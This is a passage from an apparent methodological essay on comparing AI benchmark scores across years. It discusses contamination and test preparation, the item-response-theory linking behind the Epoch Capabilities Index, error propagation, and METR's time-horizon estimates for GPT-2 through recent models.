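The timing complicates claims about pace. If developers began preparing their models more heavily in late 2023, a trend through unadjusted scores would steepen at about that time even if nothing else had changed.

### Is preparation a real gain?

One objection to adjusting for any of this is that it removes a real gain. A model that has practised word problems does solve more of them, and a user who has one to solve needn't care where the skill came from.

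The objection is right if the claim is about what people could do with the models available at each date. Preparation is part of the product, so the unadjusted score is the relevant one, provided the test resembles the use. The case for using unadjusted scores is decent for GSM8K but weaker for MMLU, because few people need a model to pick letters on a multiple-choice test, and people may read a higher MMLU score as a sign that the model knows more.

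If the claim is instead that developers got better at turning compute into general ability, preparation for one type of question can mislead, because it may not carry over to others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models, including four sizes of GPT-2, on 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.52 when they tested the models as released and 0.76 when they first fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions. Rankings after equal preparation are thus a better guide to how models will compare on other tasks.

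Unequal preparation can favour the older model. On one question-answering test, the full GPT-2 ranked 36th and Qwen1.5-14B, a model about four years younger and nine times larger, ranked 50th. After equal preparation, GPT-2 ranked 49th and the Qwen model 14th. Zhang and colleagues say the first ranking reflects a model's readiness for use and the second its potential, and they recommend keeping both kinds of test.

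Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared mathematics models that various teams had fine-tuned with the base models they started from. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models had an average reported lead of 27 points over their base models. Wang and Heckel then trained every model briefly on the test's own questions, first giving it one correct answer and then rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. After this training, the lead almost vanished. But models that had learned from the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, so some extra training adds ability that brief practice can't supply.

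The adjustment also introduces error. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source. The adjustment also requires a model that someone can still train. Outsiders can train GPT-2 because its parameters are public, but they no longer have access to the original GPT-3.

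### Deciding whether to use a pair of scores

Someone with an early score and a late score on the same benchmark can go through these steps.

1. **Find out how each tester got the score.** The essential facts are the exact model, the version of the test, any fine-tuning, the number of examples, whether the model wrote out its reasoning, the scoring method and the version of the harness. If a source doesn't give the scoring method for a multiple-choice test, reject the pair as a measure of how large the improvement was. It may still show which model is better if the gap is well above the 15 to 25 points by which a change of method moved LLaMA-65B and Llama 3-70B.

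2. **Check that the method suits both models.** Matching methods are acceptable if the early model clearly beats guessing and the late one isn't near the ceiling. Otherwise, look for each model's score under the method that suits it better.

3. **If the conditions differ, look for a closer match on the same model.** Don't borrow a correction from another model or test. If no exact match exists, use the nearest scores on either side and report a range. GPT-4 took WinoGrande with five examples, for instance, so GPT-3's one-shot and few-shot scores suggest a gain of between 9.8 and 14.3 points. Running both models again under one set-up is better where possible, as the GPT-Fathom project did with several older OpenAI models.

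4. **Look for contamination in both models.** Use scores on clean questions if the developer published them. If only the early model has been through such a check, treat the gain as an upper estimate.

5. **Decide whether preparation counts.** For a claim about what users could get from the models, leave the scores alone. For a claim about underlying ability, use scores from after equal fine-tuning, and if nobody can fine-tune one of the models, reject the pair for that purpose. GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K is good evidence that it could solve grade-school word problems. Since its training included part of the benchmark's own training set, its lead over GPT-3.5 is poor evidence of how much better it had become at mathematics in general.

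## Putting models that took different tests on one scale

Even a trustworthy score describes only one model on one test. To compare an early model with a later one that took different tests, a researcher has to estimate both the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models at the same time. This is called linking, though Epoch AI calls it stitching. The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams.

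### One equation for all the scores

Ho and colleagues fit the same equation to every score in their table:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The equation treats a whole benchmark like a single exam question.

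A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%, because each unit multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. Epoch AI writes that a gain from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two gains are equal in the sense that, on a given benchmark, both should multiply this ratio by the same factor.

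To fit the equation, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculates each model's predicted score on each benchmark and compares it with the real score. It then adjusts all the values together to minimize the sum of the squared differences. To discourage extreme estimates, Ho and colleagues add a penalty for large values (L² regularization, with a strength of 0.1). The fit takes a few seconds and produces 253 numbers from 1,324 scores. It uses no release dates or training compute figures, so the rise in capability over time that it finds is not built into the method.

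The zero and unit of the scale have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 is then expected to score 50% on WinoGrande, and one with a capability of 1 to score 73%. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

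### From arbitrary units to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relabels this scale so that two well-known models get round numbers:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the capabilities above, one unit equals about 24 index points and GPT-4 scores 125, close to its score of 126.2 in Epoch AI's 2026 list.

Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The published index is the average of a model's range, and the published interval covers the middle 90% of it. The fit now requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, instead of using a single benchmark as the reference. The program then converts the results to the index scale using the same two reference models as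 before.

Slopes can differ a lot between benchmarks of the same difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

Both reference models are recent, so any error in the estimated distance between them grows when the scale extends back to 2022. InstructGPT scores 104.6, 25 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the real distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 were a tenth smaller than estimated, and all other distances were right, InstructGPT's score would fall to about 102.

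Old values also change when new data arrive, because the program estimates everything together. From Epoch AI's earlier list, which was based on 147 models, to its 2026 list, GPT-4 rose by half a point. But LLaMA-65B fell from 111.7 to 109.7, and Vicuna-13B, a small chatbot from April 2023, fell from 99.9 to 93.9. Comparisons between models should therefore use values from the same version of the index.

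### How errors pass through a bridge

An invented example shows how linking works and where it can fail. Early model W took only test A, late model Y took only test B, and bridge model X took both. Each test has a slope of 1.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| W (early) | 50% | – |
| X (bridge) | 73% | 27% |
| Y (late) | – | 50% |

W scored 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty. X scored 73% on A, which puts it about 1.0 unit above W. X scored 27% on B, which puts it about 1.0 unit below B's difficulty. Y scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty. Y is therefore about 2.0 units better than W, or 3.6 years of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found.

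Now suppose each score has an error of 3 points. With a slope of 1, a small error in a score p changes the estimated capability by the error divided by p(1 − p), so the same 3 points change the estimate much more near the top of a test than in the middle.

| Score | Effect of a 3-point error | Progress at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 units | 3 months |
| 73% | 0.15 units | 3 months |
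| 90% | 0.33 units | 7 months |
| 97% | 1.03 units | 22 months |

If the four errors are independent, their squares add, so the error in the gap between W and Y is √(0.12² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.12²), or about 0.27 units. That is half a year of progress, which is tolerable for a gap of 3.6 years.

If X had scored 97% on A, that score would add an error of about 1.0 unit, or nearly two years. Even this figure is imprecise, because a score of 94% would put X 0.7 units lower, while a score of 100% would fit any sufficiently high capability. X took both tests, but its score on A shows little more than that X is much better than W, so a saturated test is poorly suited to linking models that took different tests.

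Errors may also be larger than three points. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the root-mean-square error between real and predicted scores is about 10 points. With errors that large in all four scores, the gap between W and Y would be uncertain by 0.9 units, or more than a year and a half. Averaging over more bridge models would reduce this uncertainty, but the early period has few of them.

The example also assumes the slopes are known. In practice the program has to estimate them, which requires models at several levels of ability on each test. If A's slope were really 0.75, X's lead over W would be 1.3 units instead of 1.0, and we could not detect the mistake from the four scores.

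### The ends of the curve

Near the top or bottom of a test, the distance on the scale between two scores depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and the data hardly favour one shape over another. Going from 50% to 97% is a step of 3.5 units on an S-curve with a slope of 1, but only 1.9 units on a straight line as steep as the middle of that curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve.

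A model's estimated position also depends on the size of the error assumed at each score level. Ho and colleagues give a 10-point error the same weight anywhere on the curve, so a score near 100% has little influence on the estimate. In the current ECI, the expected error shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. If it is 10 points at 50%, it is 3.4 points at 97%. A score of 97% therefore has more influence than in the original fit, but it still locates a model only about a third as precisely as a score of 50% does.

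On multiple-choice tests, an early model that barely beats guessing is as hard to place on the scale as a later one that gets nearly everything right. Rescaling the scores so that guessing earns zero, as Epoch AI does, enlarges the errors. On WinoGrande, where guessing earns 50%, a raw score of 53% becomes 6%, and an error of 3 points either way becomes a range from 0% to 12%. With a slope of 1, a model in that range could be anywhere from 2 units below the test's difficulty to infinitely far below it.

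Some tests also have a ceiling below 100% because their answer keys contain mistakes. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version at 43%, which leaves a maximum score of 57%. Rescaling to that maximum raises GPT-5's score on those tiers from 25% to about 44%. Without this correction, the test would look much harder than it is.

Even without guessing or faulty answers, a test's difficulty is uncertain if the models that took it all scored near the bottom or all scored near the top. Suppose a model with a capability of 0 scores 5% on a new test. The test could have a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 1, or a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. A second model half a unit weaker would score 3% in the first case and 2% in the second, a difference well within the noise. But the capability at which models should reach 50% differs by 1.4 units, or more than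 two and a half years of progress. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

On old tests, by contrast, leading models since 2023 score near the top, so the lower part of each test's curve is fitted mostly to scores from small, weak models of 2023 and 2024. Using these curves to place GPT-3 or Gopher assumes that an early frontier model and a later small model of equal capability would get similar scores on each test. That is doubtful, because newer models are often better prepared for multiple-choice questions.

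### Several abilities in one number

The equation gives each model a single capability, but a model can be better at some kinds of task than others. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second pattern besides general capability. He used the name "Claudiness" for this pattern of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

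In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six explanations of models' benchmark scores, using answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each explanation to some of the answers and tested it on others. Assuming a single general ability, a right answer received a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong answer did 90% of the time. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Assuming six unrelated abilities also gave 95%, but this explanation was the worst at accounting for why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

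One number is therefore a decent summary of a model's scores, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. Many of the 4,000 models are variants of a few originals, so the evidence is less broad than it would be from 4,000 unrelated models. A link between two tests can only compare models on what both tests measure. In the invented example, if X were half a unit better at the kind of question in A than at the kind in B, the estimated gap between W and Y would be too large by half a unit, or 11 months of progress.

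Additional bridge models help if some lean towards A and others towards B, but not if they all lean the same way, which is a real danger for the early period. The surviving GPT-3 tests cover mostly common sense, reading and factual knowledge, while many of the tests that distinguish today's best models involve mathematics, programming or long tasks. If developers improved those skills faster, the links would make progress in one kind of ability look like progress in another.

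### What a whole-benchmark score hides

Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark because its answers to individual questions are unavailable for many tests. One drawback is that the result depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding any new answers.

Average scores can also fail to follow a single S-curve as ability rises. In an invented test, half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1. A model whose ability improves from 0 to 1 gains only 5 points, because it already gets nearly all the easy questions right and still fails most of the hard ones. A model that improves from 3 to 4 gains 12 points. A single S-curve with its midpoint at 50% rises fastest there, so it would give the wrong size for both gains.

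A model of individual questions avoids both problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds one for mathematics from results on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock olympiad qualifier and contests from a site called MathArena. Each question has its own difficulty and slope, as in item response theory. To set the reference point, Epoch AI took the questions that the most models had attempted and gave the one of median difficulty a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. As in the earlier fit, a penalty discourages extreme values, but here it is set so that 95% of the slopes lie within a factor of ten of the median. Epoch AI then converted the models' abilities to the familiar scale of 130 and 150.

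The question-level method makes better use of the data but requires a record of every answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI has become cheaper, had usable records for only five of 64 benchmarks. For those five, Zhu compared each model's ability, estimated from its individual answers, with its position on a scale built from whole-benchmark scores. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's overall capability barely predicts how it ranks on them.

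Early models have too few results for the choice of method to matter much. Epoch AI's mathematics index has no results from before 2023. The report's only early data point is a GPT-3.5 result from March 2022, which it adds to the ECI.

Individual answers also carry less information than they would if they were independent. Hardy and colleagues found that models' answers to some questions stayed related even after allowing for general and benchmark-specific ability. If models tend to get two questions both right or both wrong, the second question adds little information, and an error estimate that treats them as independent will be too small.

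### Tests that change over the years

Linking assumes that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same. Contamination and preparation for the test's format can make the benchmark easier for newer models than for older ones of equal capability. The fit will then overestimate the newer models' capability.

Zhu checked for this kind of drift. His scale covers 782 models and depends on ten anchor benchmarks. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024, at least ten from later models, and enough spread among the later scores to show that it still separated models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting the other 54. This keeps new tests with few scores from distorting the link between older and newer models, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

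The check compares models from different years that have the same overall capability, to see whether they score differently on an anchor. It allows for some curvature near the ceiling, because saturation alone could otherwise look like drift. Nine anchors had enough data, and six of them showed drift: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Zhu considers this consistent with contamination, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

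The first three of these are the only GPT-3 tests among the ten anchors, so every GPT-3 test that served as an anchor showed drift. Ho and colleagues also used WinoGrande to set the zero and unit of their scale. The problem is using a drifting test to link models that took different tests. Choosing WinoGrande as the reference doesn't add to that problem, because a different reference would only relabel the scale.

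Zhu had also planned to compare models released before each benchmark with models released after it, which would have tested more directly for leaked questions. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because the data contained too few models older than the benchmark, and often none. The early models needed for the comparison are the ones with missing scores.

When Zhu removed the six drifting anchors and refitted the scale, the order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the distances between models changed enough to alter his main result. When he treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of a given level of capability fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. In his preferred analysis, which allows for error in the estimates, the price fell by 40% a year with all ten and by 29% without the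 six, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

This matters for claims about pace, which also depend on distances. Removing the six anchors changed one such result only slightly. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and 1.55 without the six. This is somewhat reassuring about average gains over a period, though measuring in standard deviations hides any change that stretches the whole scale evenly. Claims about one particular step are less secure.

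### Robustness after 2023 and accuracy before it

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choices they made. In the most informative test, they repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks.

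Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates only slightly. This is mainly evidence that the fitting program works properly, because a new reference just shifts and stretches the scale, apart from the effect of the penalty.

Other measures also provide some outside support. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks, and found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Zhu's scale, built from much of the same data with a different method, has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI.

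These are good reasons to trust the scale for recent models, but they don't apply to early ones. The main analysis and its random subsets cover 2023 onwards, where the average model has about seven scores, so if one benchmark is removed, others still connect most models to the rest. An early model may have only three or four usable scores. In the invented example, W has only its score on test A, so removing that test would remove W from the scale.

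In Zhu's results, the typical error in a model's estimated capability was 0.20 for models released in 2024 and 0.10 for those released in 2026, mainly because the newer models had taken more tests. Both groups have far more test results than models from 2020.

Comparing random subsets also can't reveal an error that most of the benchmarks share. If all the old tests had become easier for newer models, nearly every subset would overstate progress by a similar amount, and their close agreement would look like accuracy. Removing all the suspect tests at once, as Zhu did, is a stricter check. For GPT-3 it would be drastic, because it would remove WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC and leave six tests that Zhu's check didn't cover.

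A commenter under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argued that Epoch AI should extend the index backwards with old, saturated benchmarks, partly to show that the method will still work once today's benchmarks are saturated. That would be a useful trial if it included predictions. Researchers could take bridge models such as GPT-4, which have scores on both old and newer tests, and hide their old scores. They could then estimate the models' capability from the newer tests alone and check how well those estimates predict the hidden scores. Predicting an early model's hidden score on one old test from other old tests would be easier, but it would only check how the old tests relate to each other, and the distance from GPT-3 to current models depends on the bridge models.

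## Writing short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR's time horizons don't need bridge models, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It pays professionals, mostly software engineers, to do each task and records their times. A task that takes people an hour counts as harder than one that takes them a minute, whichever AI models have tried it. GPT-2 and a model from 2025 can therefore go on the same scale even if no single task is a useful test of both.

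Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. They fitted this equation to each AI model separately:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, measured as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The fit finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

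Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon. With natural logarithms, that implies a β of roughly 0.86. A model with a 9-second horizon would then succeed at 80% of tasks lasting about 2 seconds and 20% of tasks lasting 45 seconds.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish a task several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

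### Why METR needed older models

METR began with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and two sets of fairly long tasks. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The time horizon doubled about every six months, but only two of the nine models were from 2023, and the 2024 models alone showed a doubling about every three months. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by 64 and the faster one by 4,096, so METR couldn't extrapolate from this trend with any confidence.

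Data covering more years would make the trend estimate more reliable, but models from before 2023 fail almost every task in HCAST and RE-Bench. METR therefore wrote Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 much shorter tasks. Each is a single step that comes up in software work and takes people between 1 and 30 seconds.

Three of the five SWAA task types are multiple-choice decisions: picking a file, the team that should look into an alert, or the right response to a request. One question asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the options is credentials.txt. The other two types are filling in a single missing word of code and doing simple arithmetic.

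METR wrote 71 tasks without running any AI model on them, then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed. It also developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. These precautions make it unlikely that anyone picked tasks to produce a neat trend, but the set isn't neutral, because METR deliberately aimed for tasks that take people 2 to 15 seconds, the range where it expected to be able to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa (2026) concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K.

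### What the early models scored

The table combines success rates from Kwa and colleagues with METR's horizons. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, gives the first three horizons to one decimal place.

| Model on the chart | Model METR ran | Date on the chart | SWAA | HCAST | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 2.4 seconds |
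| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | May 2020 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Mar 2022 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Mar 2023 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes |

METR says its 95% intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. That would put GPT-2 between about 1 and 5 seconds, GPT-3 between 4 and 18, and GPT-3.5 between 18 and 73. GPT-4's published interval, from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, fits this pattern. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubled every 207 days across all frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

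For the SWAA questions, METR gave the models a simple prompt with worked examples, which suits a base model. The longer tasks required a scaffold, the software that lets a model issue commands to a computer and read the results. GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to use METR's scaffold, so METR never ran it on the HCAST or RE-Bench tasks. METR instead assigned it a zero on every one, because davinci-002, a far more capable model, scored zero when tested. Removing GPT-2's assumed zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

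METR ran the other two early models on the long tasks with the same basic scaffold that it used for GPT-4. In an example it gives, davinci-002 writes its commands in the wrong format even after being reminded of the right one. Some of the model's failures may therefore show only that it couldn't use the scaffold, much as weak models fail multiple-choice exams because they can't handle the answer letters. A model that couldn't get the format right is very unlikely to have been able to repair a scientific simulation. But HCAST also includes one-minute tasks, such as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and it is reasonable to doubt whether failures on those show a lack of ability.

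The equation assumes that a model with no ability scores zero, but such a model can get 25% on SWAA's multiple-choice questions by guessing. If all 66 questions had four options, the usual correction for guessing would lower GPT-2's score from 40% to 20% and GPT-3's from 65% to 53%. The real effect is smaller because two of the five question types aren't multiple choice. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only these two models' horizons and doesn't meaningfully change the paper's results. It does make GPT-2 look better than it was, so later progress looks slightly slower.

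### The join between short and long tasks

SWAA has few tasks longer than 15 seconds, and HCAST has few shorter than 4 minutes and hardly any under a minute. GPT-3.5's estimated horizon of 36 seconds falls in this gap. The model got nearly all the SWAA tasks right and nearly all the HCAST tasks wrong, so its success rate must pass through 50% somewhere between the two sets. Because there are so few tasks in that range, the estimate comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

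METR also timed people differently for HCAST and SWAA. Contractors did the HCAST tasks in the same computer environment as the AI models, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For SWAA, METR staff answered questions in a purpose-built web app, three or four times per question. The clock started after they read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

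METR had good reason to time SWAA differently, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which would swamp a 2-second task. But the HCAST times include these delays. When METR watched 50 recordings, it found that on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If METR had timed SWAA the same way, a 3-second question might have counted as a 13-second one. The early models' horizons would then be longer, and progress since then would look slower.

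The same paper shows how much this kind of mismatch can matter. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, whose creators had estimated how long each fix would take. For the easiest group, the estimates worked out at about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors needed about 33 minutes on the four such tasks they tried. For a harder group, the estimates were about right. Underestimating only the easy tasks shortened the weaker models' horizons and made progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose 6-fold on METR's own tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. (Part of the difference may be real, since the tasks also differ in kind.)

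### Substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The models that METR plots as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are later replacements for models that OpenAI had withdrawn. METR plots them at the originals' release dates, which is right only if the replacements are about as capable as the originals.

Substituting davinci-002 for the original GPT-3 matters little for the six-year trend. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of 12 frontier models' published horizons, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, gives a doubling time of 208 days, almost exactly METR's figure. The doubling time would be 200 days if the original GPT-3 had half of davinci-002's horizon, and 217 days if it had twice that horizon.

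Using davinci-002 in place of the original GPT-3 is a serious problem for anyone interested in 2019 and 2020. The published horizons imply a doubling every 248 days between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the original GPT-3's horizon was half of davinci-002's, the doubling time would be 526 days, and if it was twice davinci-002's, the doubling time would be 162 days.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the rest.

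METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the first version, and none from before 2023. It left out some models because they were no longer available and others because they had never been near the frontier. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the new scaffold. To cover the period since 2019, METR therefore combines the old estimates for these three with the new estimates for later models.

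| | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old estimates before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (−35%) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes (−57%) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (+55%) |

(The first version's doubling time since 2019 is 196 days here, not 207, because METR had added models released later in 2025.)

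Both trends use the same three early estimates, so their agreement on 196 days is weak evidence about the early years. These estimates strongly affect the slope because a point far from the average date can tilt a line much more than one near the middle. In the 12-model calculation, the two GPT-4 models are near the middle, and cutting their horizons by 35% and 57% changes the doubling time by less than a day. In a trend that starts in 2023, the same two models come at the beginning, so lowering their horizons makes the line steeper.

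Re-running the early models on the new tasks might not change their horizons much. The 66 SWAA tasks are still in the set, and models that failed nearly all the old HCAST tasks would presumably fail the new ones. But GPT-4's horizon was about 9 times GPT-3.5's in the first version and only about 6 times in the joined series, so the choice of long tasks affects the measured gain between the two models even if GPT-3.5's horizon doesn't change.

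METR also replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To isolate the effect of the switch, METR tested five models on the old tasks with both.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria, minutes | Horizon with Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
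| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. On the new tasks, however, the two programs gave nearly the same horizons for all three models METR tried. GPT-4o's horizons, for example, were 6 and 5 minutes. METR concludes that the software accounts for a fairly small share of the changes. The software can't explain the 35% fall in the March 2023 GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI retired it.

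In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Alexander Barry explains in a note for METR (2026) that the program had included a penalty on β, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it exaggerated progress. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

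The set now also has too few hard tasks to measure the best models. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was probably at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve f, which can rise at different speeds but never fall:

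log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

p is the chance of success and α is the AI model's ability. All the AI models share the same β and f, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is, on average, barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

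Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on others. The curve predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the models. The largest gains were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era.

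This complicates comparisons with early models, because GPT-4 is the usual end point and its horizon of about 4 minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes with task length. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate changes its horizon a lot, which may partly explain why new tasks cut the GPT-4 estimates so sharply.

Despite this finding, METR's horizons still seem to track ability well. When Nguyen and Fithian put their estimates of ability, α, on METR's scale, the results almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, were further from METR's. Researchers can therefore still use METR's numbers to measure the pace of improvement, though a figure like "4 minutes" may not be reliable as the literal length of task a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian note that the match is partly a coincidence and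 would have failed if the curve had been further from a straight line.

### Do errors cancel in the trend?

METR defends the early estimates mainly by arguing that the slope matters more than any single point. If the tasks are all harder or easier than their lengths suggest, every model's horizon shifts by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. There is some evidence that models tend to find the same tasks unexpectedly hard. Kwa and colleagues found that two models' success rates on the same tasks had an average correlation of 0.71, which fell to 0.38 after they allowed for task length and each model's ability.

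Kwa argues in his METR note that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is similar. In the 12-model calculation, the doubling time is 184 days with a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 212 days with 3 seconds. Kwa is right that a sixfold error in one point doesn't change the broad trend, though the 28-day difference is not negligible.

The argument about shared errors is weaker for the early models, because hardly any of the tasks that determine their horizons also determine later models' horizons. GPT-4 and its successors score 97% to 100% on SWAA, and Barry found that dropping SWAA changed their horizons by less than 10%. But without SWAA, METR would have almost nothing to measure GPT-2 or GPT-3 with. If METR's web app understated how long the short tasks take, the error would lower all three early horizons and barely change the later ones.

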